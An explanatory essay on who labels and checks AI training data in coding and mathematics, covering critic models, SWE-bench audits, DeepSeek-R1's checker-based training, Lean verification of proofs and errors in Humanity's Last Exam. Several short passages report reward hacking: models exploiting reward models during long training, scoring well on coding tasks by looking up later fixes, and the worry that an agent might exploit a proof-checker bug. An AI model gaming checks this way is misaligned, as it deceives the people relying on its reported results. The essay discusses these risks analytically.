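Contractors could also work from the critic's draft. They commonly kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and invented fewer, so the contractors contributed mostly by removing false alarms. The teams' critiques were much more thorough than those of contractors working alone, and judges preferred them 60% of the time. Judges preferred the critic's own critiques to those of unaided contractors at about the same rate, 63%.

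The researchers did not know which balance between caught and invented bugs would be best for training, because running the whole RLHF process for each setting was too expensive. For the same reason, they did not test whether a model trained on critic-assisted labels wrote better code. They warned that critics might remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones. Reward models readily learn consistent mistakes, as OpenAI had found when its summarizer learned to copy.

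### Why the contractors missed so much

McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' critiques and gave three reasons for the gap, in order of importance. Contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They sometimes lacked specific knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. And some of the planted bugs were very hard to find.

Only the last of these limits what a programmer can judge. A lab could deal with missing knowledge by giving each task to someone who knows the library. The short reviews are harder to interpret. The contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each one, could run the code and look things up, and could decline a task, which they did only 4% of the time, so lack of time was probably not the main problem. But a contractor reviewing a stranger's snippet has much less reason to keep looking than an engineer whose own product will fail if the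 code is wrong. The researchers thought it was "surely possible" to find people who could outperform their models, but did not recruit any to check.

In a stricter test of judgment, contractors saw two ChatGPT solutions to a competitive programming problem, chosen from many attempts so that one had passed the automatic tests and the other had failed. They had 20 minutes to decide which was correct and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and showing them an early critic's comments on each solution made no significant difference. This looks like a limit on the judgment of both the contractors and the critic, but no lab would choose to work under these conditions, because running the tests would have given the answer.

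The paper concludes that typical people can no longer consistently evaluate a language model's output without help. The qualifiers "typical" and "without help" matter because the study shows that ordinary paid review in 2024 missed many bugs in short Python snippets and that a model could find a good number of them. It provides little evidence of what the best engineers could have found. OpenAI also had no reason to dismiss its programmers, since it now needed them to plant bugs, rank critiques and weed out false alarms.

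### Models as authors and reviewers

Models have since taken over much of the coding at leading labs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, had not written any code for more than two months.

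Models now do much of the reviewing too. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI. The model can read the whole codebase and run the code, whereas CriticGPT, an earlier reviewer that Trębacz also worked on, saw only a snippet and was not suitable for practical use. Engineers change their code in response to 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments.

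The 2025 work also gives a partial answer to the question of how many false alarms to accept. For a reviewer that people use, Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to have a high value of

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the comment is correct, $S$ is the effort a correct comment saves, $V$ is the effort of having a person check it, and $F$ is the harm a false alarm does. Suppose that a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and the distraction and lost trust from a false alarm are as bad as losing another ten minutes. The comment is then worth making if its chance of being right is above about 21%. A comment that would save only four minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. For checks used during training, OpenAI instead tries to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms, because no engineer has to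 read them.

The reviewer uses the same underlying model that writes the code, so both may miss the same errors. The researchers compared how often authors acted on the reviewer's comments on model-written code (46%) and human-written code (53%), and concluded that the reviewer remained similarly effective. Those percentages cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they don't reflect errors that both the author and the reviewer overlooked.

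Anthropic has some evidence that a model can catch bugs its own engineers miss, and those engineers are presumably better than the contractors of 2024. *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat service before they reached users. The review would have missed the other two thirds, and an analysis of known bugs can't count false alarms.

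### What people see that tests do not

Labs train coding models largely on tasks that automatic checkers such as unit tests can score, so it matters what those checkers miss. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed code changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes addressed problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects with tests to check whether each is solved. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the 265 model-written changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human work. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

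The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, all of which those same projects had merged in the past. Even people who know a codebase very well therefore make noisy yes-or-no decisions. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would usually get. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, so the rejection rate for current models is probably lower.

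Tests can also reject correct code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the same set that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In one case, the tests required a function with a specific name that the problem description never mentioned. Three experts had independently approved each of these problems in 2024, so expert review of tests can miss flaws too.

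OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares two reviews of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1% in the agent review. No answer key exists, so the engineers may have been too harsh, or they may have been better at noticing what a test leaves out.

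### Who builds coding tasks now

A coding task for reinforcement learning consists of a prompt, a codebase to work in and a way to score the result. Mechanize, a company of about 35 people that sells such tasks to AI labs, assigns each one to a single engineer for about a week. The engineers mostly direct coding agents, because the company considers writing code by hand too slow. Most of the effort goes into making the scoring reliable, often by combining tests with a rubric that a model applies. The engineer also has to explain why current models fail the task, to make sure the fault lies with the model. A failure is useful if the model ignores the project's conventions, but not if the tests require a name the model had no way of knowing.

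Rising capability directly affects this work. A model learns from a task by comparing its better and worse attempts, so it learns nothing from a task it always solves. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, heard that a lab might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Mechanize finds that new hires usually underestimate current agents, and suggests they make their first idea ten times harder. Even a skilled programmer is no longer useful to Mechanize if they can't think of a task the model fails.

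But compute costs also give labs a reason to pay for better engineers. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, while Mechanize estimates that a lab spends around $2,400 on computing to train on each one. Buying a $2,000 task instead of a $200 one raises the total cost from $2,600 to $4,400, which is worth it if the model learns about 1.7 times as much from the better task. Carelessly written tasks can also teach a model to cheat. The interviewees' main worry about quality was that models would score well without doing the work, for instance by looking up the fix in a later version of the code.

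Vendors have raised their requirements accordingly. Surge AI's *Senior Software Engineer*, a recruiting page, offers $100 to $150 or more an hour to people who have shipped large production systems, whereas OpenAI recruited basic coders in 2022. The work has also changed, from explaining short exercises to designing realistic projects and judging an agent's work on them, so the higher standard does not by itself show that models became too capable for the earlier programmers. Less senior people can still find work. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) listed 350 open coding roles on December 5, 2026, at a median advertised rate of $60 an hour.

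Meta set up a unit of about 6,500 people in March 2026 and drafted its own engineers into it to label data, according to The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to this work. The State of AI reported that Meta let the drafted engineers opt out after a staff revolt. Meta also asked engineers across the company to use its coding agent in their daily work and submit corrections when it made mistakes. According to a memo that The Information reviewed, those corrections had already improved one model and would help train the next.

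Meta was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI at the time. A weaker model makes more errors that an ordinary contractor can find, so if capability were the reason for using in-house engineers, one would expect Meta to need them less than its rivals did. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave other reasons for labs to bring this work in-house, such as avoiding a vendor's margin and keeping training priorities secret. Meta may also have thought it had engineers to spare, since it laid off about a tenth of them in May.

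## Mathematics: from contractors to mathematicians to proof checkers

Mathematics is useful for tracing changes in who labels data because its problems come in known grades of difficulty and many have a single right answer. In 2021, freelancers wrote school arithmetic problems for OpenAI. By late 2024, professional mathematicians were writing research-level problems to test the best models. Programs marked the answers in both cases, even though models still got most of the arithmetic wrong in 2021, so better models did not simply replace one group of workers after another.

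### Freelancers write grade-school problems

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In a typical problem, the solver works out how much food three German Shepherds and two bulldogs eat in a week. OpenAI hired freelancers on Upwork to write the first thousand problems, each with a worked solution in plain English, then used the vendor Surge AI for the rest.

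The researchers relied on checking the contractors' work and describe no entrance test. They used a program to measure how similar the problems were, so that they could tell contractors when they were reusing a template. Other contractors then solved every problem again, and the researchers repaired or discarded any on which the answers differed. In a check on a smaller sample, contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems.

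GPT-3 helped a little with the writing by producing seed questions that contractors could use, change or ignore. It was much worse at answering, and a 6-billion-parameter version fine-tuned on the contractors' solutions got 20.6% of the test problems right. The contractors could have written much harder problems, but OpenAI chose school arithmetic because its models were weak. MATH, a harder collection of competition problems, already existed, but Cobbe and colleagues thought it was too difficult for measuring the progress of models at the time.

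They also had the model write 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. This produced 750,000 labels without human judgment. The researchers trained a second model, a verifier, to predict those labels. At test time the verifier picked the best of 100 attempts, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

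Cobbe and colleagues estimated, using what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need 10 quadrillion parameters to solve 80% of the test problems with fine-tuning alone. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported passing 80% with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a verifier. GPT-3.5 wrote the problems and solutions used to train the model, work that contractors had done before. The contractors' problems were still used to train the verifier and as the test.

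### Contractors mark every step

Marking by final answer can pass a solution that reached the right answer through a lucky guess or two mistakes that cancelled out. It also doesn't show where a wrong solution went wrong. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had labelers supplied by Scale AI check solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to MATH problems. The labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one.

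Candidates first had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' answers at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each round of work, and used the results to remove people whose accuracy had slipped and to write teaching material about common mistakes. The contractors produced 1,085,590 labels. After dropping quality-control questions and steps that labelers could not complete, the researchers had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, a dataset they called PRM800K.

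The automatic checker made the contractors' job easier. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that reached a wrong answer but were rated highly by the current reward model. The contractors also saw the correct final answer, so they usually knew there was a mistake to find. The planted bugs in OpenAI's later work on code review helped contractors in the same way.

Lightman and colleagues paid people to label individual steps because the checker could judge only final answers. For comparison, they trained a second reward model using the checker alone. On 234 recent questions from American science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the one trained on final answers. On 500 held-out MATH problems, the step-trained model reached 78.2%, choosing from as many as 1,860 attempts per problem.

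The models' training data differed in size and selection, so the researchers also ran a cleaner comparison on smaller models. Because human labels were too expensive for this, they used the large reward model to label the steps. Training on steps still gave better results.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) recounts how other researchers have since found ways to label steps without paying people for each one. One common method needs only a checker for final answers. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the checker counts how often the answer is right. If the success rate drops sharply after a step, that step was probably a mistake.

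People now audit samples of such labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies this method to writing software tests, and researchers read 450 of its automatic labels and corrected 46. *PRO-Step* (2026), a project on answering questions by searching, used a model to write the labels. Researchers marked 50 of the attempts themselves and agreed with the model 84% of the time. Agreement with stronger models was good on final answers (a kappa of 0.82) but close to chance on the reasoning in between (0.12). OpenAI paid contractors to write that intermediate kind of label, so it is not clear that automatic labels, though certainly cheaper, are as good.

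### Mathematicians write problems that models fail

In late 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and other mathematicians reviewed them. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so the mathematicians' effort went into the questions and the answer key. Epoch AI reported that leading models solved less than 2% of the problems when the test came out. OpenAI's o3 soon scored 25%, according to Xena's *The Future of Interactive Theorem Proving?*.

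Rising capability did change who could write the problems. A problem that every model solves is no use for comparing them, so test-makers wanted problems just beyond what current models could do. The models' ability therefore determined how much mathematics the writers had to know. In 2021, models were weak enough that school arithmetic was the right level. As they improved, test-makers needed problems in fields such as algebraic geometry, and most people who can write a good question about an everyday subject cannot write one in those fields.

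FrontierMath is a test, though, and the need for mathematicians to write tests is only indirect evidence about training data. A lab could train on a large stock of easier problems that people had written years earlier, as DeepSeek did.

### Three kinds of automatic checker

An answer matcher compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. The same number can be written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5, so developers use algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal. The method works only if the problem has a short answer, and it rewards lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random 16 times has a 99% chance of being right at least once.

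For code, the checker runs unit tests, with the weaknesses that METR and OpenAI found in them.

A proof is harder to check because it has no final answer to match. Lean, a programming language that dates from 2013, lets people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The Lean community keeps a shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on.

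Consider the claim that the square of an odd number is odd. In Lean, the author first defines a number $n$ as odd if there is a whole number $k$ with $n = 2k+1$. To prove the claim, the author has to supply a whole number that plays the same role for $n^2$. Since

$$n^2 = 4k^2 + 4k + 1 = 2(2k^2 + 2k) + 1,$$

the number $2k^2+2k$ will do, and Lean checks that the algebra is right. Suppose instead that the author mistyped the definition as $n = 2k$. Lean would happily accept a proof that the square of an "odd" number is "odd", because even numbers have even squares. The proof would be flawless, but the theorem would be about the wrong numbers.

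### DeepSeek-R1 learns from pass or fail

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason with very little human labeling. The researchers started from a pretrained model and skipped supervised fine-tuning. They gave the model problems with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second reward, which the following calculation leaves out, encouraged the model to put its answer in the required format.

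For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. The training method then worked out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely, by an amount that depends on how many of the 16 attempts passed.

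| Attempts that pass | Push on each correct attempt | Push on each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | None | 0 |
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 of 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 of 16 | 0 | None |

The checker's results replace human comparisons. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the results amount to 48 comparisons, each between a right attempt and a wrong one. The developers don't need a reward model to turn these comparisons into scores. A question that every attempt fails is as useless for training as the too-easy tasks that labs discard.

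DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Lambert's lowest estimate for a human comparison is $1, so having people judge every attempt would have cost at least $5 million, and probably much more, since an attempt could run to tens of thousands of tokens. The checker also had to grade attempts while training was running. In 2019, OpenAI had struggled to get labels from Scale's freelancers fast enough, even though its runs needed only tens of thousands of them.

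The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. After several more stages of training, the finished DeepSeek-R1 solved 97.3% of the same 500 MATH problems on which Lightman and colleagues had reached 78.2%. It made only one attempt at each problem.

### Why DeepSeek avoided human reasoning

The researchers said they did not train on human-written reasoning because it is hard to collect at scale, carries people's biases, and limits a model that imitates it to the ability of the people who wrote it. They added that written solutions often leave out reflection and checking that would help a model. They also avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, because a model learns to exploit them during a long training run and retraining them takes substantial resources.

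The ceiling argument is the strongest form of the capability explanation, but DeepSeek offered it as a hypothesis. Before training, its model failed most AIME problems, so it had not caught up with people who could write good solutions to them. The experiments also don't include an equally large set of expert solutions for comparison. An intermediate version that the researchers had first fine-tuned on a small set of reasoning examples scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which they attributed to the size of that set. But those examples were mostly the model's own reasoning in more readable form, so the result is weak evidence about what expert mathematicians could have taught it.

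The model had also learned from human reasoning, since its pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers by OpenAI's models. The researchers say this exposure let the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, 16 tries will include at least one success about 93% of the time. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, that figure is only about 15%, and most of the computing is wasted. Rising capability probably helped by making a cheap checker more useful on harder problems.

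Cost and exactness explain the choice of a checker better than a limit on what annotators could write or judge. The researchers used a rule to reward reasoning throughout the 10,400-step run. When they trained DeepSeek-R1 to be helpful and harmless, they had to use reward models, but they used them only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage because longer training led the model to exploit them. They left mathematical proofs out of the training data because proofs were hard to check.

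### Who supplied the questions and the tests

People had already done much of the work that DeepSeek's checkers depended on. The mathematics set consisted of 26,000 exam and competition questions written by people, with reference answers. For competitive programming, the official tests were not public, so DeepSeek had one of its models write programs that generate test cases. It then filtered the cases using old submissions from contestants, who had thus unknowingly labeled data for the company. DeepSeek dropped any test that a correct submission failed and kept tests that exposed incorrect submissions.

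DeepSeek also employed annotators to rewrite some of the model's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, because it believed users find first-person reasoning more engaging. A model imitated these rewrites to produce more, and people checked the results. Annotators also checked the model's reasoning on everyday requests, and the researchers used human-made data for tasks that could not be reliably scored automatically. But a model judged which of two answers was more helpful, producing a set of 66,000 comparisons.

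DeepSeek therefore still needed people where no program could decide what was right and where it wanted the model to sound a certain way. Neither use requires annotators to be better at mathematics than the model.

### Proofs that nobody could read in time

Since 2025, models have moved from competition questions to open problems, which have no answer key. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

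Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn papers did not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same error led to all three withdrawals, and a single error occurring at random had a better than even chance of being in a paper without code.

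Code doesn't guarantee that a paper is right, either. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from the same post, Xena estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Still, a reader who assumed that code that compiled had proved the paper's main result would be wrong in roughly one case in eight.

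The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, increased reliance on the proof checker. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. According to Maier (2026) in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the release contained code and a four-page note but no paper. The code was 17 million lines long. At a minute per line and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 140 years to read it.

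Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
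4. Every step of the proof is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted it.

Programs could do nearly all of this except vet the statement, which took people who understood the mathematics. They had done that before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so nobody could have worded it to fit the proof. Many of OpenAI's results had no formal statement written in advance.

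Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks with the help of an AI coding agent. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he also explains why the formal theorems mean what they should and reports a search of the files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. All his checks passed. A computer had established that the proof was correct well before mathematicians could explain how it worked. Rubinstein's explanation for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

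Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in 2026 in the number of bugs people found, with AI help, in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof, and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but built a checker with a formal proof of its soundness, and the community used it on Alpöge's code.

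### Judges of proofs and suppliers of training data

The Riemann proof is the clearest case in mathematics of a limit on what people can judge. No contractor or professor could have checked its 17 million lines in a day, so anyone who wanted a quick verdict had to use a program. Rubinstein also lists a shortened version dated November 25, so some of the length came from how the proof was written.

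Published proofs show who can judge a model's output, but they do not by themselves show who supplied its training data. The finished proofs would look the same whether OpenAI or Anthropic rewarded its models for proofs that Lean accepted, paid mathematicians to write problems, or did both. Ordinary use of Lean also leaves work for people. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how researchers at the company Axiom give its system a problem in plain language. The system translates the problem into Lean and writes a proof, a separate program checks every step, and mathematicians then write the explanation.

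Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that advances in AI now let mathematicians formally verify their own papers. Those advances should also make formal proofs easier to use in training. But a lab that trains on formal proofs needs a large supply of formal statements, and a person or another model has to read them first, because a checker will reward a valid proof even if the statement is badly worded.

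## Writing exam questions that models cannot answer

Chemistry, medicine and history have no equivalent of Lean. The nearest substitute is a question with one short, agreed answer that a program can check, but someone has to supply the question and the answer key. Epoch AI relied on professional mathematicians for FrontierMath, and two larger projects have since tried to cover nearly every academic subject. Both came to depend on people with advanced degrees. SuperGPQA turned to them only after letting students choose the material and wasting much of its early money. Humanity's Last Exam recruited specialists from the start, but researchers have disputed its answer key since 2025.

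### Why easy questions are worth so little

A test can rank models only if they score differently on it. Scale AI, the data vendor that built Humanity's Last Exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said that leading models had reached or passed human level on older exams such as MMLU and GPQA, so high scores on those exams no longer meant much.

Exam-makers look for questions that models fail outright. These questions make a good test but poor training material for the models that failed them. DeepSeek's model, for example, could learn only from questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

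SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are both test sets, and labs have published much less about buying the same kind of question for training. Labs clearly pay for tasks just beyond their current models, as Lambert reports and Barber and Denain heard in their interviews. They probably buy exam questions too, since these are easy to train on when a program can check the model's answer against the correct one. But the two exams are a much better public record of what writing such questions involves.

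### Students choose the sources for SuperGPQA

The research group M-A-P created *SuperGPQA* (2025) with ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The researchers wanted at least 50 questions in each of 285 graduate-level disciplines, including neglected ones such as light industry and agriculture. Annotators found existing problems with solutions and rewrote them as multiple-choice questions instead of inventing new ones.

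The project employed undergraduates and master's students, mainly from Tsinghua, Peking and three other leading Chinese institutions. It also employed more than 80 experts who either had a PhD or were working toward one.

At first, the students found the source problems themselves. Expert reviewers kept judging the results too easy or unreliable, and by then the project had wasted a significant portion of its early funding. From then on, only experts could choose sources. They looked first for worked examples in textbooks and used multiple-choice questions from websites only when they had little else. Calculation problems that annotators converted to multiple choice usually separated strong models from weak ones better than multiple-choice questions already online. Experts also had to attach a screenshot of each original problem, which made later checking much faster.

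Of the experts' two complaints, only the first, that questions were too easy, has much to do with rising capability. Whether a question is too easy depends on what models can already do, and a model may have seen many times a problem that a master's student finds demanding. A wrong answer on a website would be wrong however weak the model. The researchers do not report how many questions failed for each reason. They also describe the screenshots as part of the experts' version of the job, so some of the improvement may have come from better procedure. The two groups were also close in training, since a final-year master's student and a first-year PhD student might differ by a year.

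Some experts also trusted exercise websites to confirm their own answers, and the project later spent a lot of time and money correcting the resulting errors. GPT-4o and other models often gave the same wrong answers as these websites, using the same wrong steps, which suggests that the models had learned them from the sites.

A wrong answer key would be a particular problem in training. If a model never produces the key's wrong answer, all its attempts fail and the question only wastes computing power. If the model has memorized the wrong answer from the same website as the key, some attempts will match the key, and training will make the mistake more likely.

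### What the students still could not judge

Students still rewrote the questions, translating them into academic English, turning them into multiple choice, and adding details such as which country's law applied. They also helped to produce the wrong options. The finished questions have 9.67 options on average, so a blind guess is right about one time in ten.

They were bad at telling whether a wrong option was really wrong. This is fairly easy for a calculation, where any number other than the right one is wrong. But if the question asks which of ten statements is correct, each wrong option is a claim about the field, and the question fails if one happens to be true. The best models of the time also struggled to write good wrong options for such questions, so the project imposed a standard way of rewriting them.

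Results on GPQA, an older exam in graduate-level science, suggest that general ability helps little here. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, experts with PhDs got 65% of the questions right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with web access, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. A bright student checking a claim in an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as those outsiders.

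The researchers used seven models to help find bad questions. They were most suspicious when several models chose the same option that the answer key marked wrong, whereas He, Zhou and colleagues sent experts the tutoring transcripts on which models disagreed with one another. When models agreed against the key, either the key was wrong or the models had all memorized the same bad explanation, and a person had to find out which. Experts spent more than 30 minutes on each suspicious question and could use the web freely. The project then trimmed the questions that were easiest for models. On the finished set, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.82%.

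### Prizes for defeating the models

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The prize fund was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors whose questions were accepted could also become co-authors of the paper.

Contributors submitted a question, an answer and an explanation through a website, which tested the question on several leading models. The question advanced only if the models failed, except that one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then read those questions, but did not have to verify the full explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes.

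The trouble with this arrangement is that a model also "fails" a question when the answer key is wrong. Let $e$ be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, and $h$ the share of sound questions that defeat the models. If nearly all the wrongly keyed questions get through, their share of the survivors is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)h}$$

If contributors got the answer key wrong on 5% of their 70,000 attempts, those 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that got through. Even a 3% error rate would give 16%. The real rate is unknown, and many of the attempts were presumably revisions of the same question. But a filter like this can produce a fairly unreliable exam even when the experts writing the questions are fairly careful, and five minutes of review is unlikely to fix it.

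More review was affordable. Having an expert spend 30 minutes on each of the final 2,500 questions would have taken 1,250 hours. At $200 an hour, the top rate one vendor quoted to Reuters in 2024, this would have cost $250,000, half the prize fund.

The organizers did some of this checking afterwards, by inviting the public to report errors and recruiting students from leading American universities to solve samples of the questions in full. They also wanted questions that a model could not answer with a search engine. According to Scale AI, staff used AI search tools to find questions that might be easy to look up, removed the ones that were, and replaced some of them from a backup pool. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes an earlier version with 2,700 questions.

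### How many answers are wrong

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions. It concluded that 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points, conflicted with published evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human reviewers with an AI analysis and released a smaller set of questions that passed the check.

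Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. From their audits, they estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam. In a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions that several experts reviewed, the rate was about 18%. It rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question, a rule that Phan and colleagues considered close to FutureHouse's method. They defended using several reviewers because one of them sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that proved the answer right. Some questions also came from contributors' own laboratory work, which a literature search could miss.

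FutureHouse's range is about 25% to 33%, so the two sides nearly agree once they count in the same way. Most of the remaining dispute is about whether one reviewer's objection should be enough to flag a question. If three experts review a sound question and each wrongly objects 5% of the time, they will flag 14% of sound questions when one objection is enough, but less than 1% when it takes two. On a very narrow subject, though, the one reviewer who objects may be the only one who knows the answer, and a majority vote would then keep a flawed question.

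The point about laboratory work is weaker than it looks, because an answer that only its author can confirm does not belong in an answer key, even though it may well be right.

Physics has a similar problem. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) needed reliable physics questions for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of how well models check reasoning. Yeadon, a physicist at Durham University, had contributed to the exam. The researchers closely examined 99 text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning, and rejected the official answers to 16 as incorrect or unphysical. They corrected the answers to 14 of these and kept them in the study.

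### Repairing the exam

The largest review came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions in two stages:

1. Outside specialists, mostly with master's degrees or doctorates, judged each question, answer and explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then passed a question only if they had positive reason to think that both it and its answer were sound. They passed 668.
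2. For questions that looked repairable, two teams of specialists separately proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined them. They repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

More than 668 answers were probably right, because the reviewers applied a strict standard and many repairs changed only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score. The test results allow a better estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole exam after the repairs, and 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If all of the gain came from those questions, they make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the exam. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. These figures cover text-only questions and include some repairs to notation, so the share of plainly wrong answers is probably lower.

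The same results support the suspicion that the filter selected for mistakes. GPT-5.2 scored 14% on the faulty questions before the repairs and 52% afterwards, but only about 40% on the rest of the exam. Once corrected, the faulty questions were easier than the sound ones, as one would expect if many had entered the exam because of their faults. Another possible reason is that the repair teams used models' answers as evidence, which may have biased the corrected key toward answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues say that experts made the final decisions.

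### From 8% to 74%

When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 53% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and in November Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The first and last figures are not quite comparable, because o1 had no tools and because the exam was built from questions that similar models had already failed, so the first models were bound to do badly. Still, within two years models could answer most of the exam.

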